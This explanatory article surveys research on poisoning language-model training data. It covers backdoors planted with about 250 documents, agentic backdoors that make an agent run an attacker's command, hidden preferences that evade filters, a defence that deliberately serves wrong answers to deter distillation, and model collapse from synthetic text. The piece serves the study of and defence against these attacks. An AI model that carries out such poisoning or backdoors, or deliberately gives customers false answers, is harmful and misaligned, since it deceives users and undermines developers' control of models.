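Developers could avoid much of the problem by buying data from publishers they trust. Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that a market for paid content had emerged. Another Hacker News commenter saw poisoning as a way to enforce such a market, because companies would have to pay to get real data instead of the false data served to scrapers. This would be a success for publishers who want payment, but it would defeat the stated purpose of Poison Fountain, which is to damage the models.

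### AI companies that poison their own answers

AI companies face a similar problem when competitors copy their models. In distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to a strong model and trains a cheaper model on the answers. A company can't easily tell these questions from those of ordinary customers. One proposed defense is to give wrong answers to a random share of all questions, so that the copy learns the errors.

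*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this with two open models from Alibaba. The larger one, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the company's product and answered 10,000 questions on math, programming and general subjects. For the corrupted answers, Jiang told it to work through each problem but reach a wrong result, so that the style would not reveal the error. Jiang then trained the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the answers.

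The table shows scores on 500 competition math problems and on a conversation test marked out of 10. "Customer" means the answers that users of the larger model would receive. The customer scores under each defense are calculated from the percentage losses that Jiang reports.

| Defense | Math, customer | Math, copy | Conversation, customer | Conversation, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 8.44 | 8.20 |
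| 5% of answers wrong | 75.4% | 66.6% | 8.34 | 7.84 |
| 15% of answers wrong | 68.4% | 65.6% | 8.30 | 7.75 |
| 30% of answers wrong | 60.0% | 66.6% | 8.05 | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 12.6% | 31.4% | 8.26 | 7.74 |

Poisoning the service's answers lowered its math scores for customers by 3.8%, 12.8% and 23.5% as the share of wrong answers rose, but hardly changed the math scores of the copy trained on those answers. At the highest share of wrong answers, the copy was better at math than the service. The copy learns from thousands of examples, most of them correct, so a wrong answer affects it less than it affects a customer, who has only that answer. The copy's programming scores didn't fall consistently either, and were highest when 30% of the answers were wrong.

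Conversation is the only area where poisoning hurt the copy more than the customers, but the differences are small. The judge was also the model the copy started from.

Giving only final answers, without the reasoning, did much more damage to the copy's math. This defense withholds information instead of adding noise, and it was even worse for customers, for whom the math score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Rewording the answers gave no reliable protection.

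Jiang tested only one pair of models, from the same family, and the smaller one was already capable before it copied anything. Wrong answers might do more harm to a weaker model that has more to learn. But the copier in this experiment asked each question only once and trained on the answers without checking them. A real competitor could ask several times and compare the answers, or run the code and check the math, while most customers would use the answer they got.

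## How much noise it takes to damage a language model

The copied model in Jiang's experiment hardly got worse at math when 30% of its training answers were wrong. In other research, models trained on data that was one-fifth random gibberish predicted ordinary text almost as well as models trained on clean data. Yet 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model trained on roughly 200 billion words. The amount of noise that does harm therefore depends mainly on the kind of noise. That amount is hardest to estimate for fluent false claims, because their effect depends on how many competing true statements the data contains.

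### Random tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers track pretraining progress by prediction loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, measured how this loss changes when part of the training data is meaningless. They trained models with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design and 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on web text with random tokens added. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. The gap was even smaller between models that had trained for equally long on clean text.

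The damage is small because the preceding tokens almost always show whether the next one belongs to gibberish or to real text. After a run of random tokens, the best prediction is that almost anything may follow. Learning this does not change the best prediction after "The capital of France is". Ru and colleagues prove that if gibberish and real text never begin the same way, and the share of noise is small enough, the model that is best for the clean data is also best for the mixture. They suggest that the same reasoning helps explain why one model can learn many languages, since text in one language is close to noise for another.

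The researchers also warn that noise may make a model less accurate at later tasks, but their figures barely support this. They trained two kinds of classifier on each model's output and averaged the accuracy over four tasks, such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic.

| Noise in the training data | Accuracy with a linear classifier | Accuracy with a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
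| 1% random | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% random | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% random | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% from a narrow range of tokens | 69.78% | 71.08% |

Accuracy doesn't fall as random noise increases. The only clear drop is in the last row, where the noise came mostly from a small part of the vocabulary, and that drop disappears with the more flexible classifier.

Web noise would usually make up far less than 5% of a training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage changes with the dose. They measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and found that it roughly follows

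*Δ* ≈ *Cε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the share of poisoned tokens, and *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. They prove that *a* would normally be exactly 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the share of poison. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and a model that learns more from rare examples is also more exposed to poison.

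The results from Ru and colleagues imply an *a* of about 1.2, since four times as much noise added about five times as much loss. If the same curve held at lower noise levels, 0.1% noise would raise the loss by about 0.002%. This extrapolation is rough because it relies on two rounded numbers, but even with an *a* of 1 the increase would be only 0.004%.

Tarpit text imitates short runs of real English, so the preceding words are a weaker sign that the next one will be nonsense. Neither paper reports a test of such text. However, it probably makes up a tiny share of a real training set, since researchers found only one tarpit page in the parts of FineWeb they searched.

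### Noise that makes training fail

Random noise can also make a training run diverge, meaning the loss jumps and does not come back down. The developer may lose a great deal of expensive computing time. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this at Oxford and Meta with models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as failed if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 consecutive steps. Two runs with the same settings can end differently, so they ran each configuration with 20 random seeds, which determine the model's starting values. None of the runs on clean data failed.

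For their main experiments, the researchers used the most harmful kind of noise they found, which was made up of only five different tokens inserted at random places in real documents. The choice of tokens made almost no difference. Noise drawn from a larger part of the vocabulary caused fewer failures, and so did noise that replaced real tokens. Some real web noise also uses few different tokens, such as the long strings of digits and letters that programmers use to identify files.

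Failures became more common as the noise increased. Among models with 540 million parameters, no run failed at 30% noise and all 20 failed at 70%. Depth, the number of layers that process the text one after another, mattered much more than the width of each layer. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in three of 20 runs with only 5% noise.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that random noise does little harm. Ru and colleagues used much smaller models, drew their noise from the whole vocabulary, and added it to the training data as separate material. When noise interrupts real sentences, the model cannot learn gibberish and language in separate contexts.

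The models that failed also lacked a common safeguard called QK-layernorm. Each layer computes scores that determine how much a token draws on each earlier token. If the largest scores grow too much, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and training becomes unstable. QK-layernorm rescales the quantities used to compute these scores. When Zhang, Garg and colleagues added it to the models with 540 million parameters, no run failed, even at 70% noise. They don't report the same test for the 35-layer model.

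To make training fail, a flooder would therefore need to get an enormous amount of very repetitive noise past the filters, and the developer would need to have left out the safeguard. The researchers modeled their training schedule on a run of 15 trillion tokens, 5% of which is 750 billion. Even among the runs that did not fail, those with more noise had a higher loss on clean text, so the researchers recommend cleaning the data first and using QK-layernorm where that isn't possible.

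### Fluent false claims

A false sentence about an aircraft maker can begin exactly like a true one. The model learns gibberish separately from true text, but it can't do that here, so training on false and true statements pushes the same prediction in different directions.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how few biased comments can change a model's preferences. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text. Between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from short comments that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether the model gave new sentences praising the favored company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped.

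The comments clearly shifted the models toward the favored company. The shift was about as large in big models as in small ones, particularly at the higher doses. But most of it disappeared after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. About 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. The test compares probabilities, so it doesn't measure how often a model would recommend Boeing in an ordinary answer.

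For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length Graf and colleagues describe. They estimate that when a spammer tries to post a comment on a random web page, the comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set, so the spammer would have to try about eight million pages.

Changing a specific fact in a language model seems to take many documents, though most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning finished models. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact by fine-tuning typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more if the fact is implausible. Plausible facts need fewer distinct documents if the model trains on each document repeatedly. But for one implausible fact, replacing 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered the model's score on a test of belief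 from 80% to 50%.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a similar test of 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's "belief rate" was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so the last 400 documents added only four percentage points. The two studies measured belief differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

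In both studies the false documents came last and made up all or nearly all of the new training data, whereas a false page on the web competes with true pages in the same collection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text also affects how far a model adopts a false fact. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers added or removed pretraining documents about particular facts. Adding documents consistently helped models learn a fact and removing them made it harder, but neither guaranteed the result. A flooder therefore can't count on succeeding just by publishing more pages than everyone else.

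The damage also depends on whether the false statements agree with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines models trained on data that contradicts itself. When the errors varied, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability, with all the wrong answers sharing the rest. When the errors followed a single coherent rule, models of every size tested failed to filter it out. The paper concludes that what survives is "consistent or learnable false structure, not falsehood as such".

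This is a problem for Poison Fountain, which writes a new document for each request. If one program gives the wrong radius for the Earth and the next gives a different wrong number, the errors don't reinforce each other, while real pages repeat the correct radius. The service might do more damage by always giving the same wrong radius, but a developer could then search for that number and remove the pages containing it. Nobody has tested this on a model trained on the service's output.

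### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a simple backdoor takes very little data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

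The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

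The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their percentage of the training data, because a model learns nothing about what should follow a trigger word from clean documents that don't contain it. Suppose someone adds 250 documents containing an invented trigger word and another 250 that give a false date for a battle. No real page contains the trigger, but one in 100,000 gives the battle's true date.

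| Real pages in the collection | Trigger documents as a share of the collection | Share of pages with the trigger that are poisoned | Share of pages dating the battle that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 billion | 0.0000125% | 100% | about 1% |

If there were twenty times as many real pages, still none would contradict the trigger documents, but they would outnumber the false dates by 80 to one. Nightshade is similar because its images have to outweigh only the clean images of one concept.

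The example leaves out any forgetting during the rest of training. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may make up for the extra clean data by learning from fewer examples.

Poison without a trigger behaves more like the false date. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary questions and answers that carried a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the count.

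Souly and colleagues designed their 250-document attack to change a model's behavior only when the trigger is present, and the models still wrote coherent text without it. Their result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents make a model worse in general. If 5% random tokens raise the loss by only 0.2%, the gibberish in 250 documents can hardly affect ordinary text. A backdoor therefore doesn't achieve what the makers of Poison Fountain want, which is to damage models for everyone.

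The number 250 also applies to a very simple behavior. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex one, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained them further on clean data to act as agents. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

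With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in five runs. In a model with 4 billion parameters, 2,500 documents produced a success rate of 1.4% and 50,000 produced 0.8%. These were single runs, so the difference is probably chance. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, raised the rate to 10.5% for one kind of trigger and 92.7% for another. Even then, the model averaged 58.5% on general tests before the agent training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

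No one yet knows whether the count stays constant in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The later pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues used smaller models. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size and expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

### Filtering

Public filters judge a page mostly by its form, so they remove much crude gibberish and let many fluent falsehoods through. A developer could also have a language model rewrite each document before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the biased claims kept their meaning.

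*Phantom Transfer* shows that some poisoned data is hard to find even for a defender who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defenses, and none reliably stopped the attack. A language model given a description of the attack and the preference it promoted caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of filter had caught every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger.

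Rewording every answer with another model helped somewhat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 44% of tests after training on the reworded data, compared with 64% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the examples. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. But the attackers wrote all the fine-tuning data, whereas someone who posts false pages controls only a tiny share of a pretraining set. The experiment therefore shows a limit of filtering but doesn't suggest that flooding the web would have the same effect.

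### Dilution

Adding clean data should weaken poison that teaches false facts or hidden preferences like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, but it made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make poison stronger in some cases.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, since a model can pick up traits from the output of a copy of itself even when the text seems unrelated. This copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned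 Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model can attribute the German to the task and ignore the name. Clean examples show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The model's tendency to speak German when it sees the name, as a share of the full effect, is

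*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. *a* represents how strongly training resists linking German to the task, and *c* how strongly it resists linking German to the name. *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task is a more prominent feature than the name.

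For illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76% if they closely match the poisoned ones, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated. This matches the experiment, in which the German disappeared completely when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

The effect also appeared without any hidden signals. In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give outdated bird names to Michael. Adding training examples that gave other users modern bird names raised the share of 19th-century-style answers to questions mentioning Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%.

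These experiments used small models, mostly fine-tuned on carefully matched data, and did not test pretraining. At very low doses, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again once there was less than one poisoned example per batch (the group of examples a model processes in one training step). Most clean pages in a web crawl would also have little in common with a particular piece of poison. The more practical risk is that a developer tests a suspicious dataset by itself, finds no effect and then mixes it with similar clean data.

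### Later training

Training on clean data after pretraining removes some kinds of poison better than others. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, more clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted largely survived such training. For the more effective trigger, the success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

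Larger models kept less of the bias toward one company after instruction tuning, but more of the agent backdoor. The trigger may explain part of this difference. Clean training data rarely contains an attacker's trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

Correcting a false fact may also leave its other effects in place. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a task in which a model's answers about capital cities determined a scored choice of cards. Training on true documents restored the correct answers but not the choices that depended on them. They also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models kept asserting that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number of arrests. A developer who checks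 only whether a model gives the right fact could miss such effects.

Even if a developer finds a backdoor, there is no reliable way to remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, after a research program that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2019. The program's most successful way of finding backdoors was to work backward from a model's behavior to the trigger. But large language models have so many possible triggers that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible, according to the report. A developer who cannot remove a backdoor may have to clean the data and retrain the model from scratch.

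## What happens when models train on the output of other models

False claims and hidden triggers harm a model through their content, but generated pages might also do harm simply because a machine wrote them. Some of the web text that developers now collect for training comes from older models. If a new model copies their errors and omissions and adds its own, the faults could build up with each generation.

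People who flood crawlers contribute very little of the AI-generated text on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote or edited text on 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, or hundreds of millions of pages. The search described earlier found only a few hundred tarpit and Poison Fountain pages.

Most machine-written text exists because it makes money or saves work. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites that consist mostly of machine-written prose and found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, on 79.6% of them, compared with 59.9% of other sites. The difference was small among sites that came up in searches for how-to questions. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses. By contrast, 18 sites on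 narrow subjects such as eggs shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

### How much of the web machines write

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things. Visokay and colleagues count all archived pages, old and new, as does a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples only newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers new articles, and He and Govindan count whole sites.

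| Study | What it counts | AI share | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected for detector errors; range 22.9% to 24.4% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% | Corrected in the same way; range 32.2% to 33.4% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
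| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Most pages carry no date |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | about 35% | None in their own tests on texts of more than 50 words |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% | False alarms 1.4% to 1.8%; average misses 0.1% to 2% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% | False alarms 0.12%; misses many sites written by new models |

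The two figures for all English pages, 32.8% and 10%, differ widely even though both studies used the same archive and the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which removed about 42% of what the archive had captured. Bestvater and colleagues report no such minimum. Bestvater and colleagues also chose a cutoff that matched the detector company's commercial product, whereas the cutoff Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed.

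Visokay and colleagues then corrected for both kinds of error. Their statistical model is elaborate, but the basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In their tests, the detector identified about 72.5% of English texts written entirely by AI. If it identified the same share in the Pew study and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, correcting for these errors would raise the 10% figure to about 13%. Most of the gap must therefore come from the cutoff and the short pages.

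The figures for new material agree better. Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the same share that Dolezal and colleagues found among new websites a year earlier. But according to Pew Research Center's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample. Graphite's earlier estimate, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), relied on one detector with a 4.2% false alarm rate. The new study averages the results of three detectors, and its figures are about three percentage points lower.

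Graphite reports that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages was still rising, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before 2025. A constant share of new articles can keep raising the overall share as new pages replace old ones, but it would not by itself make the overall share rise faster. Older sites switching to AI might explain part of the increase. He and Govindan saw signs of such a switch in 14% of the sites for which they had enough pages from before and after ChatGPT.

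Detecting AI-generated websites is also getting harder. A method developed by He and Govindan missed all 67 sites they made with a website builder in September 2026 and every site they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector caught all the pages they tested from that builder, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method.

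Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as the share of AI-written content grew, and found no significant change. But they found that AI-written sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, so a model that uses them as training data may train on a narrower range of ideas.

### How variety disappears

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

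A bell curve shows how this can happen even without any false data. Take *n* measurements from a normal distribution, such as people's heights, and calculate their average and variance (a measure of spread). Throw the measurements away, draw *n* new ones from a normal curve with that average and variance, and repeat. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so each new curve tends to be a little too narrow:

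expected variance after *r* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)^*r* × original variance.

With *n* = 100, each round loses 1% on average, so an average of about 37% is left after 100 rounds. A few runs keep much more and raise this average, while a typical run keeps only about 13%.

The formula applies when the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean, which means dividing by *n*. Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 to correct the bias, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero in the long run. The average stays constant because ever fewer runs have very large variances.

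Extreme values disappear first. The table shows what happens if the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the average stays the same, with standard deviations based on the original variance.

| Distance from the original average | Share of the original data | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 32% | 10% |
| More than 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 0.09% |
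| More than 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.00007% |

Values beyond one standard deviation become about three times rarer, while those beyond three become nearly 4,000 times rarer. The average also drifts, with a root-mean-square shift of about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds, so the final curve is likely to be centered in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

Rare facts can disappear in a similar way. Suppose one page in 10,000 mentions a certain village. A random sample of 10,000 pages has a 37% chance of leaving the village out. A model that copied the frequencies in that sample would never mention it, and neither would any model trained on that model's output. A village mentioned on ten times as many pages has only about a 0.005% chance of being left out of the first sample.

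Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the original model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The later models still learned part of the task but predicted real text less well. They produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

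### Replacing old data or adding to it

The mathematical results of Shumailov and colleagues assume that each model's output completely replaces the earlier data. Their general formula allows the next dataset to mix new output with the previous data and the original data, but the proofs set the shares of previous and original data to zero. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint in this condition.

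Developers can keep the web pages they collected before chatbots existed. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that if the real data is kept and each model's output is added to it, the error stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds of training follow.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose each round adds *n* = 100 new values to the collection, and the next curve is fitted to everything collected so far. By round *j* the newest batch makes up 1/*j* of the collection, and the expected loss of variance in that round is 1/(*nj*²) instead of 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the expected loss over endless rounds is about 1.6%, compared with 63% after 100 rounds of replacement.

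Whether a bounded error counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that researchers use the term in eight ways, some of them conflicting, and that several of the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions.

Later work supports the complaint about definitions. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) defines collapse as a long-run error higher than the first model's. In its simplified language model, replacing the data each round without adding new human text eventually multiplies the squared error by *n*, the number of samples per round, while accumulating data multiplies it by at most about 2.6. An error 2.6 times as large would count as collapse under this definition but not under Gerstgrasser and colleagues', because it stops growing.

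### Fresh human text

People also keep writing, which neither version of the bell-curve example allows for. Bakshi and Chakraborty studied training sets in which a share *α* is new human text and the latest model wrote the rest. If every round uses *n* samples and the same *α*, the squared error settles at

*E* = *E*₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *α*)²),

where *E*₀ is the error of a model trained only on human text. For large *n*, the error ends up about 5.3 times as high as *E*₀ if 10% of the data is fresh human text, and 1.3 times as high if half is. At 76%, the share of pages without AI text in the estimate by Visokay and colleagues, it is only 6% higher than *E*₀.

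Models can improve from one round to the next if the training sets keep growing. The error then falls toward zero as long as the human share of the data stays above some fixed minimum. It can also fall toward zero while the human share keeps shrinking, if the data grows fast enough. For example, if the human share falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, growing the number of samples in proportion to *t*² is enough.

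These results come from a model that learns the next word separately for each context, so it cannot apply what it learns in one context to another. The theory also assumes that human language stays the same. In a small experiment, Bakshi and Chakraborty trained a model similar to GPT-2 on movie plots. It collapsed when it trained only on synthetic plots, held roughly steady when old data accumulated, and improved in one of the two setups that added fresh human-written plots each round.

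If fresh human text matters this much, website owners may affect models more by withholding their writing than by adding junk. An owner who sends crawlers into a tarpit does both. Even if filters remove the junk, the developer still lacks the real pages. The loss would be greatest if sites with little AI text withheld their pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, AI text appears on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. It is also least common on the sites that other important sites link to most.

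Developers can raise the share of human-written text by filtering out pages that a detector flags as AI-written. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for the resulting share is the same one used earlier for decoys. Suppose 67% of English pages are human-written, and the detector keeps 95.5% of those and 27.5% of the AI pages, the rates that Visokay and colleagues measured. Filtering then raises the human share to about 88%. If the detector misses all text from newer models, filtering hardly changes the mixture.

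### When a model meets its own output

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) considers a worst case instead of an average one. In its game, an adversary secretly picks a language from a known set and shows a learner one valid sentence after another. The learner must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. In the replay version, the adversary can also show the learner sentences the learner produced earlier, including invalid ones, without identifying them as the learner's own.

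Some learners are guaranteed to succeed after a fixed number of examples, whatever the language. Replay doesn't weaken this guarantee or increase the number of examples needed. The learner can ignore any sentence that matches its own earlier output, but it must also limit what it produces at first. Otherwise the adversary could show it one real sentence and then nothing but its own output.

Replay can break weaker guarantees. For some infinite sets of languages, a learner can normally succeed after a number of examples that depends on the language, but not with replay. If the learner must commit to a whole language from the set instead of producing single sentences, replay can make it fail even when the set is finite.

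The defense in the proof resembles watermarking, in which a developer marks a model's output so that software can recognize it later. The defense would be harder to apply on the web, because people edit chatbot output and most of the AI text a developer collects may come from other companies' models.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models this mixing among many developers as a disease that passes back and forth between two populations, text collections and AI models. A collection counts as infected once it contains enough synthetic text to cause measurable harm, and a model catches the infection by training on it. Filtering cures collections, and retraining on clean data cures models. Whether the infection lasts depends on the reproduction number,

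*R* = √(*β*_D *β*_M / ((*γ*_D + *μ*_D)(*γ*_M + *μ*_M))).

D and M stand for data and models. *β* is the rate of infection, *γ* the rate of cure, and *μ* the rate at which old collections or models go out of use. Contamination dies out from low levels if *R* is below 1 and persists if *R* is above 1.

Wang's three scenarios give *R* values of 1.1, 2.6 and 6.6. In the middle scenario, filtering cures about 10% of infected collections a month. It would have to cure about 80% to bring *R* below 1 without any other change. But Wang presents these scenarios as illustrations, and the 10% is a rough guess based on how accurate detectors are and how many platforms use them. An *R* above 1 also means only that contamination persists, not that it does much harm. The formula from Bakshi and Chakraborty suggests that a moderate share of AI text does little harm.

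In Wang's experiments with GPT-2, the share of synthetic text in the training data mattered much more than the number of models that wrote it. Drawing the synthetic text from several models, whose errors differ, reduced the damage slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but had no effect when half of it was.

### Why selected synthetic data can help

Frontier models kept improving through 2026 even though their developers trained them on synthetic data. The theory of model collapse does not rule this out, because it assumes that each model trains on a random sample of the previous model's output, while developers choose which outputs to use.

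Suppose a model solves a certain kind of math problem correctly 30% of the time. If it trains on all its answers, 70% of the examples are wrong. If a checker accepts 99% of the correct answers and 1% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the accepted answers are correct, so the training data is far more accurate than the model that produced it. If the checker instead accepts half of the wrong answers, only 46% of the accepted answers are correct.

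When synthetic data improves a model, the improvement comes from whatever checks the data. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that, under broad conditions, synthetic data can't support a better estimate than the original data could, unless it brings in new information about the truth. A program that runs code against tests provides such information, as does a person who corrects an answer. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which synthetic data restored the usual gains from larger training sets when there was a way to verify it.

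Selection can also speed up collapse if it favors typical examples. In the bell-curve example, keeping only the values within one standard deviation of the average leaves 29% of the variance after one round. Random resampling took 100 rounds to reduce the expected variance to 37%. A quality filter that selects for conventional prose could narrow a training set in the same way, even if every sentence it accepts is true.

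Machine-written text on the web has already been partly filtered, because people tend to discard a chatbot's worst drafts before publishing. Bakshi and Chakraborty suggest that this filtering helps protect later models from weak ones. But people who publish for advertising money may select for clicks more than for accuracy, and most subjects have no equivalent of the tests used to check software.

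Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining more than later stages of training, which mostly use newly generated data or feedback from tasks. This may help explain how models could improve while the web became less varied. The models' improvement doesn't show that AI text is harmless, because better methods and more computing power could hide a modest loss, and general tests could miss the disappearance of rare knowledge.

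To measure the loss, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the machine-written pages. Myakala and colleagues tried a small version of this by fine-tuning models on contaminated text, and found no loss of accuracy attributable to the contamination. Their results also suggested that removing human-written text while filtering out synthetic text is a risk.

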